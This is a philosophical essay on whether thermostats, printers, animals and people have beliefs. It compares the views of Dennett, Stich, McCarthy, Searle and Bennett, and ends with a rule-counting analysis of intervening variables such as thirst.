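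### What it takes to be a believer

In 1971, Dennett defined an intentional system as one whose behaviour people can at least sometimes explain and predict by ascribing beliefs and desires to it. He added that this definition didn't imply that such systems really have beliefs. An observer could call a computer's states "belief-analogues" and make the same predictions.

By 1981, Dennett had dropped this reservation. He now held that to be a believer is to be an intentional system, one whose behaviour is "reliably and voluminously predictable via the intentional strategy". To believe a proposition p is to be an intentional system whose most predictive interpretation includes the belief that p. A good interpretation attributes many beliefs at once, so if two sets of beliefs predict one of the mouse's movements equally well, an observer has to see which set better predicts the rest of its behaviour.

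The thesis counts many things as believers. Dennett applied the strategy to birds, fish, spiders and clams, and even to apple trees that are "cautious about concluding that it is spring". He excluded the lectern in his lecture hall because anyone could predict, without the strategy, that it would stay put. But he included the thermostat, and Jonathan Bennett complained in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* that the unity condition would have excluded it.

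The thesis also implies very little about what goes on inside a believer. In *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, first published in the early 1980s, Stich (2011) recounts Dennett's example of two robots that engineers build to act like a woman called Mary. Ruth's internal processes match Mary's to any level of detail one likes. Sally produces the same actions by a different kind of computation, so her delays and mistakes may differ from Mary's. Mary's beliefs and desires predict the actions of all three equally well. An observer who takes the intentional stance therefore has the same reason to ascribe Mary's beliefs to Sally as to Ruth.

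### Is belief only in the eye of the observer?

An engineer who understands a thermostat can predict what it will do without mentioning beliefs, while someone with no mechanical skill may find it easier to say that it thinks the room is cold. If having beliefs depended on whether an observer needed the intentional stance, the thermostat would have beliefs for the second person but not for the engineer. Dennett agreed that this would be intolerable and admitted that some of his earlier writing had invited the objection.

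Robert Nozick had put the objection in terms of people. Suppose some Martians can predict everything humans do from the motions of subatomic particles. They can calculate days in advance which ink marks will record the closing Dow Jones average on a paper tape. They can predict people as an engineer predicts a thermostat, without using the intentional stance or even the design stance. It would seem to follow that, from the Martians' point of view, people have no beliefs.

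Dennett replied that anyone is free to adopt the intentional stance or not, but how well it would work if someone did adopt it is an objective fact. The Martians don't need the stance to make their predictions, but if they never take it they will miss a pattern that is really there. (He later defended this claim at length in "Real Patterns".)

Dennett illustrated the pattern with a stockbroker who decides to order 500 shares of General Motors. The Martians can predict exactly how the broker's fingers will move as he dials and how his vocal cords will vibrate as he speaks. But the market would have gone on in the same way if he had dialled with another finger or used different words, or if a different broker had made the call. Dennett compared this to a spark plug socket. Someone who doesn't realize that many different devices would work in that socket doesn't understand the engine, even if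 she knows everything about the plug that is in it now.

The Martians could presumably repeat their calculations for each of these alternatives and find that the market behaved the same way every time. But to say what the alternatives had in common, they would need some equivalent of the concept of ordering 500 shares. The example makes a good case that people's behaviour contains patterns that a particle-by-particle description leaves out. Dennett's further claim that having beliefs is nothing more than fitting such a pattern needs a separate defence.

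In a second example, a Martian and a human compete to predict what will happen after a telephone rings in Mrs Gardner's kitchen. She answers, "Oh, hello dear. You're coming home early? Within the hour?" She asks whether the caller is bringing the boss to dinner and tells him to pick up a bottle of wine and drive carefully. The human predicts that a car will stop in the drive within the hour and that two people will get out, one of them carrying a bottle in a paper bag. The Martian makes the same prediction, but he has to calculate a vast number of physical interactions, including the braking at a junction five miles away that prevents a collision.

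The human knows nothing about the junction, but her prediction holds up because the husband will adjust his movements to whatever happens on the way. If he wants to get home and believes that another car is about to hit him, he will brake. If the first shop is closed, he will probably try another. Her success would look like magic to a Martian who had no concept of beliefs and desires.

Dennett noticed a flaw in this story. A Martian who enters a contest with a human already treats her as having beliefs about the outcome and a desire to win. He concluded that any being that observes, predicts and communicates must take the intentional stance at least towards itself, so the Martians can't lack the concept of belief even if they fail to apply it to us.

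People who want to know when an AI system counts as an agent have also read *True Believers*. *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, a summary of it on the discussion site LessWrong, concludes that there is no observer-independent fact about whether something is an agent, although how well the intentional stance works for a given observer is objective. This gives the observer a larger role than Dennett did in his reply to Nozick, where he held that the Martians, who have no use for the stance, would still be wrong to deny that people have beliefs.

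Stich attacked the thesis with another science-fiction case, in which we discover that some people are organic puppets remotely controlled by Martians. Dennett had conceded that such a discovery would upset our ordinary judgements about who is a believer and a moral agent. Stich asked why it should, since the puppets' behaviour would be just as predictable as before. One possible reply is that we would now interpret the behaviour best by ascribing the beliefs to the operators. If an operator looked away from his screen while a puppet was facing a fire, we would expect the puppet to stay where it was. But if nothing the operators did ever revealed their control, this reply would fail, and Dennett would have to count the puppets as believers or admit that the source of behaviour matters too.

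### What happens as a thermostat becomes more complicated

Dennett regarded the thermostat as about the simplest intentional system worth discussing. An observer might credit it with half a dozen beliefs, such as that the room is too cold, that the boiler is on, and that it should turn on the boiler if it wants the room warmer. But a thermostat has no concept of a boiler or heat, so Dennett restated its beliefs with letters in place of these concepts. It can believe that the A is too F or too G, and that to make the A more F it should do K.

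The letters could stand for almost anything. If the same mechanism could regulate the water in a tank, A could be the tank and F could mean "full". One of the thermostat's states is about a particular boiler only because someone has connected the thermostat to that boiler.

Dennett then imagined giving the device an eye that can pick out people who are huddled and shivering, and an ear so that they can tell it how cold they are. He also gave it some knowledge of geography, so that if it learns it is in Winnipeg in December, it can conclude that it is probably somewhere cold. It can also choose its own fuel, buy it from the cheapest reliable dealer, and check the draught-proofing.

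After these additions, the state that stood for "too cold" can arise from, say, a thermometer reading, a complaint or an inference from the date, and it can lead to several actions. Far fewer meanings for A, F and G now fit all these connections. A tank of water, for instance, has no occupants to shiver or complain, and buying fuel does nothing to fill it. With enough additions, only one reasonable interpretation remains, although Dennett thought others would always be possible in principle.

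The richer device also responds to more changes in its surroundings. If someone attached the original thermostat to a water tank overnight, it would work as before, whereas the richer one would detect the change and its internal state would change accordingly. People detect even more. Dennett borrowed Hilary Putnam's example of Twin Earth, an imaginary planet that differs from ours only in ways nobody can detect, such as the chemistry of the liquid people there call water. Someone moved there overnight would notice nothing, but only because the two planets are so alike. In Dennett's view, real representation of the world does not suddenly begin at any point in the series from thermostat to household robot to person.

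The devices at the upper end of the series resemble the full-fledged believers of the propensity view. Both can use one piece of information for many tasks and combine it with other information to decide what to do. For Diamond, the degree to which something has a belief depends on this breadth. Dennett thought that even the bare thermostat has minimal belief-like states, and that breadth makes it more definite what those states are about. He also took into account the ways a system can acquire information, while Diamond's definition mentions only what the system does with it.

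The two views can disagree about a chess computer. Its opponent may have no better way to predict its moves than to treat it as a rational player, so it is a clear example of an intentional system. Yet it uses its information about the position of a knight only to play chess. Dennett himself called its rationality "pinched and artificial" for this reason. On the propensity view, information with such a limited use falls well short of full-fledged belief.

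Dennett did expect complex believers to need a complex interior, since a device that can see anything in a room needs a much more elaborate structure than one that sees only people shivering. He also saw some reason to think that this structure includes something like sentences. Giving a machine a little more to perceive or do tends to multiply the complexity of its design, yet a brain of limited size copes with almost unlimited new words and behaviours. Human language was the only known system of representation that could be extended so freely. Dennett therefore expected some loose version of the language of thought to prove correct, but he considered it a separate hypothesis. If it were false, people would be just as predictable, so they would still have beliefs.

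### Stich's objection: people aren't that rational

An ideally rational agent believes everything that follows from its beliefs, and people plainly don't. Stich argued that if we adopted Dennett's concept of belief, we could no longer describe ordinary mistakes. Suppose an astronaut sets the controls wrongly and sends the craft into a spin. He may have made a slip in a hand calculation, or he may have known about the gravity of a nearby asteroid but forgotten to allow for it. We easily understand both explanations, but neither could be true of an ideally rational agent, because each describes someone who fails to draw the right conclusion from what he believes.

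Whether someone drew a conclusion can also determine whether we blame him. Stich imagined Oscar, a safety engineer who failed to stop an operation that led to an explosion. The data in front of him implied an equation that any competent engineer would have recognised as a sign of danger. But nobody could have derived it at the time, because the derivation depends on a theorem that a mathematician proved six months later. Oscar has a good excuse because he didn't believe what his data implied. He would not have this excuse if people believed everything that follows from their beliefs.

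Dennett had said that when an intentional prediction fails, people first suspect that the person lacked some information or had unexpected goals, and question his rationality only later. Stich thought this was wrong about familiar errors. When a boy at a lemonade stand gives him two cents too little in change, Stich first supposes that the boy isn't yet very good at sums, not that he thinks a quarter is worth 23 cents or that he is a cheat.

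Dennett answered such cases in more than one way, and Stich complained that he often seemed to give both answers in the same paper. In one answer, Dennett argued that natural selection favours creatures that form true beliefs and reason well, so the gap between real creatures and ideal ones should be small. Stich objected that selection favours useful beliefs, whether or not they are true. An animal that falls ill after eating something and then treats every similar food as poisonous will have many false beliefs, but it may do very well if it has plenty of other things to eat. An invalid habit of inference can likewise give the right answer in most situations a creature meets. These are good reasons to doubt that evolution guarantees rationality. The overcautious animal is still easy to predict, but only for an observer who knows how it overgeneralises.

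In his other reply, Dennett granted that nobody predicts what their neighbours will do purely by deducing what a rational being would do. People also learn from experience what others tend to forget, overlook and get wrong, and correct their predictions to match. But he insisted that these corrections are "laid over a fundamental generative and normative framework". On this version, a customer can start by assuming that the boy wants to give the right change, and then allow for small boys making mistakes in subtraction.

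Dennett was reluctant to build the mistakes into the concept of belief itself, and in 1971 he had used chess to explain why. Suppose that, in a large population of poor players, the average game contains three illegal moves that neither player notices. We would still say that these people play chess and sometimes break its rules, not that they play a different game whose rules permit three illegal moves. Dennett thought that people who contradict themselves are likewise open to criticism, and that no rule of belief entitles them to a certain number of contradictions.

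The analogy is a good defence of the idea that rationality is a standard for beliefs, but it is less help to someone who wants to define belief by predictive success. To predict how the poor players will move, an observer has to know which mistakes they make, and Dennett said that at this point she should stop talking about chess moves, or beliefs, and take the design or physical stance. But if she can predict the boy best by saying that he believes a quarter is worth 25 cents and is bad at subtraction, then by Dennett's 1981 definition this should count as the best interpretation of him, even though it makes him less than fully rational.

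Stich preferred to give up the ideal. He proposed that when we say someone believes p, we mean that he is in a state similar to the one that would lead us to assert p sincerely. This explains why we have no difficulty attributing beliefs to someone who makes a mistake we might make ourselves, but do have difficulty when the mistake is bizarre. Stich contrasted Oscar with Otto, whose job is to order an evacuation if a red light flashes. Otto says that he had memorised the instruction, was paying attention and saw the light, but that it never occurred to him to order the evacuation. Nobody would accept this, because we can't imagine failing in that way, so we look for a hidden motive or something he didn't know.

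Stich also doubted that there are facts about what every creature ought to believe. When an insect flies past a frog, ought the frog to believe that there is an insect there, that there is food there, or only that flicking its tongue will put something tasty in its mouth? It isn't obvious which of these follows from Dennett's rules. Stich's own proposal doesn't provide an answer either, since the frog's state doesn't closely resemble any of ours, but it does predict that we will find the question hard.

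### People who contradict or deceive themselves

Dennett and Stich disagreed most sharply about people whose beliefs seem to conflict. In 1971, Dennett considered someone who sincerely contradicts himself. We can take him at his word and credit him with irrational beliefs, or assume that he is rational and conclude that he can't mean what he says. Dennett found neither choice satisfactory and held that there is "no coherent Intentional description of such an impasse". Stich replied that we have no trouble describing a man who has miscalculated the balance of his bank account.

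Ten years later, Dennett put the point more moderately. The intentional strategy works well although no real agent is perfectly rational. But when people seem to hold contradictory beliefs or to be deceiving themselves, it doesn't produce a clear and stable account of what they believe. Dennett thought that in these cases there is no fact about exactly which beliefs the person has, whereas someone who thinks of beliefs as definite internal states may say that the person has one particular set of beliefs that the strategy can't discover. Dennett compared these cases to a partly melted amplifier. An engineer can't draw its wiring diagram, although there is nothing mysterious about its physical condition.

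Dennett denied that this made belief a matter of opinion. Two interpretations of a person may predict what the person does about equally well, and better than any others, but whether they do is an objective fact. Daniel, the graduate student, sincerely says that low-wage workers deserve equal respect but doesn't treat them that way. One interpretation credits him with the belief and treats his behaviour in the diner as a lapse. Another denies that he has it and explains his statements and votes in some other way. If neither predicts his conduct better overall, Dennett's account implies that nothing further settles what he believes. Schwitzgebel came to a similar conclusion from Daniel's dispositions.

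Dennett did not expect two radically different interpretations of a whole person to do equally well in practice, because a rival interpretation would have to fit the enormous amount that people do and say.

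## Thermostats and printers: whether belief talk that adds nothing can still be true

Diamond would drop belief talk about a printer because we can describe the printer fully without it. The same is true of a thermostat, yet Dennett counts it as a minimal believer. They agree about how both devices work but disagree about whether a statement can be true of a device when it adds nothing to an accurate description of it.

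### McCarthy's thermostat and the number 1

McCarthy ascribed three beliefs to his thermostat: that the room is too cold, that it is too hot, and that it is OK. He also gave it one goal, that the room should be OK. He ascribed to it no beliefs about other subjects, such as who won the battle of Waterloo, and none about its own beliefs. The words "too cold" are ours, so he saw no need to say that the thermostat understands them.

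He chose these beliefs using conditions that he thought any good assignment of beliefs to a machine should meet. The beliefs should come from observation, messages or earlier beliefs, and should be as consistent as possible. The machine should mostly do what it believes will achieve its goals. An observer should also ascribe no more beliefs than she needs to explain what the machine does, so a stone gets none. The thermostat's beliefs are consistent, come from observation and lead to actions that serve its goal, although it does no reasoning.

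McCarthy admitted that nobody needs these beliefs to study thermostats, and that he defended them partly to provoke people who regard such talk as sloppy. He claimed only a modest benefit. When the upstairs of his house became too hot, he considered whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed that it was too cold there, or the furnace thermostat mistakenly believed that the water was too cold. Neither was mistaken; a controller had tried to turn off the hot water, but a valve was stuck. The two hypotheses about beliefs helped him decide where to look for a fault, but so would the hypothesis that one of the thermostats was reading low.

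The thermostat may not pass McCarthy's own test, which makes an ascription legitimate if it expresses the same information about a machine as about a person. If we hear that Maria thinks the room is too cold, we expect her to put on a sweater, shut a window or complain, depending on what else she wants, whereas we expect a thermostat only to close a switch. McCarthy could reply that he ascribes mental qualities one at a time, and that Maria and the thermostat both register that the room is colder than it should be and tend to act accordingly. On Diamond's view this is too little, because Maria's belief consists in her readiness to do all those other things.

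McCarthy's best argument for including the thermostat doesn't depend on whether it is useful to talk about its beliefs. In *Comments on Dennett's True Believers* (1979), he compared calling a thermostat intentional to admitting 1 or 2 to the number system. *The Little Thoughts of Thinking Machines* (1983) explains that we wouldn't bother with the concept of number if we only thought about sets with one member. But we also think about larger sets, and the number system works best if it includes 1 and even 0, although we seldom need to count a set with nothing in it. McCarthy argued that a theory of the mental qualities of machines should likewise include the thermostat as its number 1, with a stone as 0. He had picked the thermostat because we can understand it without the concept of belief.

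The argument works only if more complicated machines continue the series. McCarthy's example of such a machine was an operating system that doesn't run a user's job. It may not know that she wants the job run, it may think that her account is out of money, or it may have tried and found the job too big for the available memory. The programmer who wrote the system might be able to translate these statements into facts about the computer's memory, but a user usually can't. Even someone with a complete listing of a program may be unable to observe its current state, and simulating it could be a billion times too slow. That person may still be able to predict what the program will do by ascribing beliefs to it.

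McCarthy thought Dennett's criteria for belief were too strict. He doubted that ascribing beliefs always requires ascribing goals, and he compared the criteria to starting the number system with 2 in order to convince sceptics that numbers make sense.

### Searle's objection

The philosopher John Searle thought McCarthy's claim was absurd. In a passage reprinted in Futility Closet's *Hot Air* (2024), he calls it his favourite exaggerated claim about computers. He once asked McCarthy what beliefs his thermostat had, and McCarthy listed the three. The story is funny only to people who already agree that thermostats believe nothing, so it isn't an argument.

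Searle did have an argument about machines in general, the Chinese room. As McCarthy retells it, a person who knows no Chinese memorises rules for manipulating Chinese characters. When someone gives him a Chinese sentence, he applies the rules to produce a reply, and the exchange makes an intelligent conversation. Searle concluded that computers, which also just follow rules, can't understand Chinese or anything else. If he is right about a system that can hold a conversation, then a thermostat can't understand anything either.

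McCarthy replied that Searle had confused the person with the process that the person carries out. A computer executes only its own machine language, but a program running on it may execute programs written in a different language. In the same way, the process may understand Chinese even though the person doesn't.

McCarthy has a simpler reply about the thermostat, since he never said that it understood anything. Nor did he say that all machines have beliefs. He pointed out that it is hard to ascribe beliefs or goals to cars, even though they are more complex than thermostats. Searle could still insist that nothing can believe what it doesn't understand. That would rule out the thermostat, but McCarthy could answer that he was using "belief" in a less demanding sense.

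### Why Dennett excludes the lectern

Dennett also had to exclude some objects, because the intentional strategy seems to work on things that plainly have no beliefs. He suggested, for example, that the lectern in front of him might believe it was at the centre of the civilised world and want above all to remain there. A rational agent with that belief and desire would stay put, as the lectern does.

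He disqualified it because the strategy gives us no new predictive power, and because we made up the beliefs and desires to fit.

If something has no beliefs whenever attributing them adds no predictive power, then a thermostat whose mechanism we know has none either. An engineer who knows that the switch closes at 66 degrees and opens at 70 can't predict anything more by adding that the thermostat thinks the room is cold. But Dennett can't exclude the thermostat for this reason without excluding us too, since Nozick's Martians know our mechanism as well as the engineer knows the thermostat's.

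Dennett's complaint that we made up the lectern's beliefs to fit its behaviour is more useful to him, because it doesn't depend on what the observer knows. We can work out what a thermostat ought to believe from its purpose and surroundings, then predict what it will do in a situation we haven't seen. McCarthy quotes the instructions for an electric blanket, which warn that a control left on a cold window sill will "think" the entire room is cold and make the bed too hot. The lectern's beliefs don't support predictions like this. An agent that wanted to be in the lecture hall would try to get back if it were carried out to the car park. The lectern would stay where it was, and we could keep explaining its behaviour by its beliefs and desires only if we invented a new desire to be in the car park.

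So Dennett can say that a thermostat has beliefs and a lectern doesn't, but the same reasoning also seems to cover stranger cases, such as lightning. An electrician once told him that lightning always wants to find the best way to the ground but sometimes gets tricked into taking the second-best path, which helped explain how to protect a water pump. Dennett conceded that some such attributions might be metaphors or "outright frauds". But he thought it would be an endless task to separate things that really have beliefs from things we find it useful to treat as if they did, and he said the strategy works a little even in the worst cases.

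Dennett's definition of a believer sets a higher standard, since it requires behaviour that the intentional strategy predicts "reliably and voluminously". A thermostat's behaviour can be predicted reliably, but there isn't much of it, so a thermostat barely meets the definition, if at all. Dennett described granting it beliefs as "going along with the gag", and he never said how many predictions are enough.

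### Bennett's unity condition

Bennett asked why we should ever explain behaviour by beliefs and desires if chemistry can explain every movement more precisely. In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, he answered that belief talk can group behaviours that chemistry does not. For example, an animal may seek food in many ways, and those episodes may share no chemical feature that its other behaviour lacks. Bennett thought that not knowing the chemistry would be a poor justification for belief talk. He also rejected the idea that we may adopt any stance we like without justification, which is how much of Dennett's writing sounded to him.

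This led him to the unity condition. According to Bennett, in *Folk-Psychological Explanations*, a system has genuine beliefs and goals only if some class of its inputs and outputs meets two requirements:

- A single account in terms of a goal covers the whole class: on each occasion the system did what it did because it thought that this was the way to reach the goal.
- No single mechanistic generalisation covers the same class.

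Suppose whenever a sea animal detects a trace of a certain chemical in the water, it waves its tentacles and brings them towards its mouth. We could say that it wants food and thinks this movement will bring some. But the rule about the chemical already predicts the movement every time without mentioning food, so Bennett would not ascribe beliefs to the animal.

Now suppose that another animal finds food by various smells, sights and sounds, and gets it by running, swimming, climbing or killing. The only thing the inputs have in common is that each is evidence that something the animal can do will bring it food, and the only thing the movements have in common is that they tend to bring food. If we drop the idea of getting food, we are left with a list of unrelated inputs and a list of unrelated movements. Bennett thought that this was why we could say that the animal wants food and thinks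 its actions will bring some.

A mechanistic generalisation, as Bennett used the term, links one type of stimulus to one type of movement. Whether stimuli are of one type depends on an animal's own senses. For example, an animal that responds to frightened animals of many species may be detecting a single characteristic smell in situations that look very different to us.

Variations in degree or direction don't count as different mechanisms either. A chameleon flicks its tongue at flies in different places, so we might well say that it wants each fly and thinks a flick of the tongue will catch it. Bennett expected that if we found one simple mechanism linking the fly's position to the tongue's movement, thoughtful people would respond, "Oh, so that's all it was!", and withdraw what they had said about the chameleon's thoughts.

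The philosopher Christopher Peacocke objected that the condition denies beliefs about fly-catching to any creature that has only one way of catching flies. Bennett (1990), in *How is Cognitive Ethology Possible?*, replied that varied inputs are enough. If an animal always gives the same warning call, but many different sights and sounds can prompt it, we have good reason to say that the animal thinks a predator is nearby. The reverse could not happen, because if exactly the same smell led an animal to climb on one day and dig on another, and each was the right thing to do, nothing would explain how it had picked the right action.

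The condition also has to allow for mistakes, because animals sometimes seek food where there is none. Bennett therefore defined a comparison set for each episode, made up of situations that are relevantly similar to the actual one, given the animal's senses, and in which the animal really can do something to get food. The animal is seeking food if what it does would probably get food in those situations. For example, a fox might dig at a burrow that still smells of rabbit after the rabbit has gone. Digging would probably get the rabbit in similar situations where it is still there, so we can say that the fox wrongly believes there is a rabbit in the burrow.

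An observer still has to decide what the animal believes. Suppose it snaps at flies and sometimes catches a scrap of bark of the same size and shape. It may wrongly take the bark for a fly, or correctly think it is getting something small and dark. Bennett would look at the rest of its behaviour. If it has other ways of catching flies but ignores every other chance to eat bark, it probably wants flies and was wrong about the bark. If it never encounters flies or bark in any other way, perhaps we shouldn't describe the snapping in terms of beliefs at all. The same test would also help with Stich's question about what a frog believes when an insect flies past, provided the frog deals with insects in other ways.

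The unity condition avoids the problem that knowledge of the mechanism creates for Dennett. Davidson took Bennett to mean that an animal could lose its beliefs because we discovered a single mechanism. Bennett answered that it matters whether such a mechanism exists, not whether we know about it. So the engineer and the person with no mechanical skill should give the same verdict on a thermostat.

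Meeting the condition isn't sufficient for belief. Bennett imagined Joe, who hates all and only the cities he knows that have a ward system of government. There are about forty, and he hates each for a different reason. We can group his hatreds under "ward system", but this doesn't explain any of them or give us reason to expect him to hate the next such city. An animal's many ways of getting food could in principle be a coincidence too. Bennett therefore required something that makes the pattern more than a coincidence, such as natural selection, learning or a designer. If an animal inherited certain mechanisms because they brought its ancestors food, it probably has others that do the same. In that case, if we have seen it run, swim and climb for food, we have some reason to expect it to dig for food too.

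### The condition applied to three devices

To apply the condition to a thermostat, we collect the occasions when we might say that it tries to keep the room near 68 degrees. Each time, the input is the temperature at its sensor and the output is the movement of a switch. The rule that the switch closes at 66 degrees and opens at 70 covers every occasion without mentioning 68 degrees as a goal. Turning the dial changes the numbers in the rule but doesn't add a mechanism. Bennett concluded that the account in terms of beliefs is false, though it may be stimulating for philosophers.

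Bennett discussed vending machines rather than printers, and he thought them even less like believers than thermostats are. A thermostat does things that bring about the temperature it is set to, but a vending machine does nothing to get coins, so it is hard to say what goal its beliefs would serve.

The printer is a better candidate because its light tends to bring someone with more paper. Suppose its goal is to have paper to print on. On every relevant occasion, it reads "empty", stops printing and turns on a light. One rule covers every case, so the printer fails the condition. The reading's two effects don't change this, because both occur every time.

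A belief ascription can be inessential but true, so *The propositional character of belief* needs a further step to get from "inessential" to "false". Bennett's condition supplies it by holding that belief ascriptions are false wherever a single mechanism accounts for all of a thing's behavior. If he is right, the printer doesn't believe that it is out of paper.

The printer also doesn't make a mistake when its light comes on while the tray is full. Its sensor is faulty, and the rule linking the sensor's reading to the light still predicts that the light will come on. Bennett said we can deny that a vending machine makes errors without denying that complex animals do.

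Dennett's enriched thermostat does much better. Its inputs include thermometer readings, the sight of people shivering and spoken complaints, which are of different sensory kinds but are all evidence that the room is cold and that the device could do something about it. Its outputs, from turning on the boiler to buying fuel, are alike only in that they help to keep the room warm. The device can also make mistakes, such as turning up the heating in a warm room because someone is shivering with a fever. The comparison set for that case contains rooms where people shiver from cold, and turning up the heating would be right in those. The device's designer gave it all these mechanisms to keep people warm, so we have reason to expect that it has others.

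All the evidence of cold presumably passes through some central state of the enriched thermostat, but this doesn't make the thermostat a single mechanism in Bennett's sense. He was classifying inputs and outputs, and the inputs that lead to the central state are still of many kinds. He even suggested that a system might need some physical overlap between its inner routes to count as thinking.

The verdict changes gradually as the engineers add parts. If the system had only a thermometer and a device that detects shivering, two short rules would cover everything it does. Bennett accepted that the condition is a matter of degree, and he judged many intermediate cases "permissible but not very good".

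### Dennett's reply

Bennett urged Dennett to adopt the unity condition as doctrine, and thought Dennett already relied on something like it. Dennett had written that finding a "much too simple mechanical explanation" of an animal's behaviour counts against a more elaborate account of what the animal believes.

Dennett (1993), in *Evolution, Teleology, Intentionality*, replied that what one theorist calls a unifying concept another may call shorthand for "a mere disjunction of tropisms", meaning a list of fixed reactions. A sceptic could say that even the versatile hunter just runs when it smells one thing and climbs when it hears another, and that "it wants food" is only a label for the list of such reactions. Bennett can't deny that such a list exists, since he held that any thinking animal is a tight cluster of many mechanisms.

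Dennett also denied that there are any genuine intentional systems in the strict sense, even among people. He compared the ideal to a frictionless bearing, which real bearings only approximate. Engineers range from dull ones who stick to their habits to those with brilliant insights into what a design needs, and he saw no point in that range at which someone becomes flexible enough to count as a genuine intentional system.

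This is a good argument against drawing a sharp line, but Bennett hadn't drawn one. The two also agreed that evolution or learning can give us reason to expect more reactions than we have seen. They still disagreed about whether anything is too simple to be on the scale. Bennett thought the thermostat was, and Dennett's reply does little to defend its place there. "It wants food" can at least be shorthand for a long list of reactions, and there may be more we haven't seen. The thermostat has only one rule, so there is no list to shorten, and we have no reason to expect another rule.

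Dennett agreed that a vending machine is a worse example than a thermostat, and said he had chosen it for that reason. His machine accepts both American quarters and Panamanian quarter-balboas. Its owner counts accepting a balboa as a mistake in the United States, but will count accepting a quarter as a mistake if he moves the machine to Panama. Dennett held that nothing deeper than the users' purposes determines which coins it accepts by mistake. He challenged people who believe in deeper facts about more sophisticated systems to show what makes those systems different. Bennett can point to the animal that takes bark for flies, whose other behaviour is evidence that it made a mistake. A vending machine has no other behaviour that could provide such evidence.

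### What is only a dispute about the word

Bennett had used the word "registers" for simpler systems. If we said that the thermostat registers that the room is cold, rather than that it believes this, McCarthy, Dennett, Diamond and Bennett could agree about nearly everything. They could even agree that the thermostat resembles a believer in some ways, since Bennett called the resemblance real and worth pointing out.

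Whether the statement "the thermostat believes the room is cold" is true then depends on what "believes" implies. If it implies only that something registers a fact and acts on it in pursuit of a goal, the statement is true, although the engineer has no use for it. Similarly, someone who already knows that there is a chair in the room and no other learns nothing from hearing that the number of chairs is 1, but that statement is still true. If "believes" also implies a readiness to use the information in other ways, as Diamond holds, the statement about the thermostat is false.

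Bennett's claim that a single mechanism makes a belief ascription false therefore depends on the ascription implying more than the mechanism can do. This is plausible for the chameleon, because someone who says that it wants the fly will probably expect it to try something else if its tongue can't reach, and finding a single mechanism would show that it won't. But nobody expects a thermostat to find another way to heat the room when the boiler fails, so learning how it works doesn't show that any such expectation was wrong.

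McCarthy's comparison with numbers assumes that one theory will cover everything from thermostats to people. Dennett agreed that the same principles of interpretation apply throughout, but he warned that understanding how a simple intentional system works inside gives us very little basis for understanding a complex one. If he is right, thermostats can help clarify what we mean by ascribing a belief, but we won't learn much from them about what goes on inside a dog.

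The most practical disagreement is about what else a system will do with its information. McCarthy considered a thermostat whose wires to the furnace have been cut. He still wanted to say that it knows whether the room is too cold, because saying so might help someone repair it. But in a cold room, this thermostat can only close its switch. The enriched thermostat would still see people shivering and hear them complain, and it might ask someone to light a fire. Anyone who expected the same of the simple thermostat, on the grounds that it too believes the room is cold, would be wrong.

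## How much each account lets an observer predict

An observer can predict far more from a woman's belief that she is out of paper than from a printer's belief that it is out of paper. The observer could measure the difference by counting the rules needed to make the same predictions without mentioning either belief.

### Counting rules

An intervening variable is a single inner state that connects many causes to many effects, so an observer doesn't need a separate rule for each pair. The psychologist Neal Miller used thirst as an example. An experimenter can make a rat thirsty by withholding water, feeding it dry food or injecting it with salt solution. A thirsty rat presses a bar for water more often, drinks more, and tolerates more bitter quinine before it stops drinking. An observer who links each cause directly to each effect needs nine rules. If she links each cause to thirst, and thirst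 to each effect, she needs only six.

In general, connecting *m* sources of information to *n* uses takes *m* × *n* direct rules, or *m* + *n* links through one inner state. The table compares Miller's rats with Diamond's two main examples, the printer and the person. The figures for the printer and the person are only illustrations. The printer's follow Diamond's description, and the person's are invented.

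| | Sources (*m*) | Uses (*n*) | Direct rules | Links through one state | Pairs an observer can predict unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Printer with an empty tray** | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| **Thirsty rat** | 3 | 3 | 9 | 6 | 4 |
| **Person out of paper** | 10 | 50 | 500 | 60 | 441 |

The last column matters most for prediction. Suppose the observer has seen all three treatments make rats press the bar, and has seen rats deprived of water drink more and tolerate more quinine. She has seen five of the nine pairs. If a single state produces all these effects, she can predict the other four, for example that a rat will drink more after an injection of salt. If the nine rules are independent, her five observations give her no reason to expect this.

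For the person, 59 well-chosen observations would be enough to predict the other 441 pairs. If an observer has seen her buy paper, borrow some or put off printing after finding the tray empty, he can expect the same range of behaviour when a colleague tells her the paper has run out. With the printer there is nothing left to predict, so, as Diamond thought, crediting it with a belief adds nothing.

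An inner state with only one use never reduces the count. If ten different signs of a predator prompt Bennett's animal to give its single warning call, ten rules can connect the signs directly to the call, while going through an inner state takes eleven links, ten in and one out. But Bennett was asking whether the signs had anything else in common, which the number of links doesn't show.

The totals also depend on how finely we divide sources and uses, and Diamond gave no rule for telling one context from another. Counting differently could erase a small difference, such as 9 against 6, but a difference as large as 500 against 60 would remain under most ways of counting.

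### Is one inner state responsible?

A theory can be economical without being true. MacCorquodale and Meehl (1948) noted that the behaviour theorist Clark Hull treated "intervening variables" and "hypothetical entities" as roughly the same thing. But "thirst" could be just a convenient label for nine connections, or a state of the rat that produces all the effects. The observer has good reason to trust her four predictions only in the second case.

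The psychologist Andrew Whiten applied the idea to apes in a 1996 chapter, *When does smart behaviour-reading become mind-reading?* He asked when an animal that predicts others' behaviour counts as understanding their minds. In this case, the intervening variable is part of one animal's picture of another.

Whiten gives a human example in a chapter he later wrote for Sperber's collection *Metarepresentations* (2000). Tom sees Samantha watch someone hide food in one of two places, and correctly predicts that she will find it. He has no direct access to her mind, so his brain must group observable facts, such as her watching the food go into a container, as signs of a single state we call "knowing". If several kinds of evidence lead him to treat her as knowing, and he then predicts several kinds of action, this one state can replace many separate rules linking each kind of evidence to each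 kind of action.

Hoffman (2003) reports in *A Reading of Andrew Whiten's When Does Smart Behavior-Reading Become Mind-Reading* that Whiten accepted that a purely behavioural explanation can replace the mental one at every level of sophistication. Whiten argued, however, that the mental explanation becomes more economical as the network of causes and effects grows. Hoffman agreed that we should think of minds as intervening variables, but doubted that this settles whether an animal has a concept of other minds.

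Povinelli and Vonk (2003), in *Chimpanzee minds*, denied that crediting chimpanzees with thoughts about minds makes explanations of their behaviour simpler or more powerful. A chimpanzee can find out what another sees only from signs such as the other's posture and the direction of its head. It therefore needs to know what behaviour tends to follow such signs, whether or not it also thinks about minds. Andrews (2016), in *Snipping or Editing?*, explains that both sides appealed to simplicity. Povinelli and Vonk wanted to remove a step from the explanation, while their opponents wanted to replace many rules with one.

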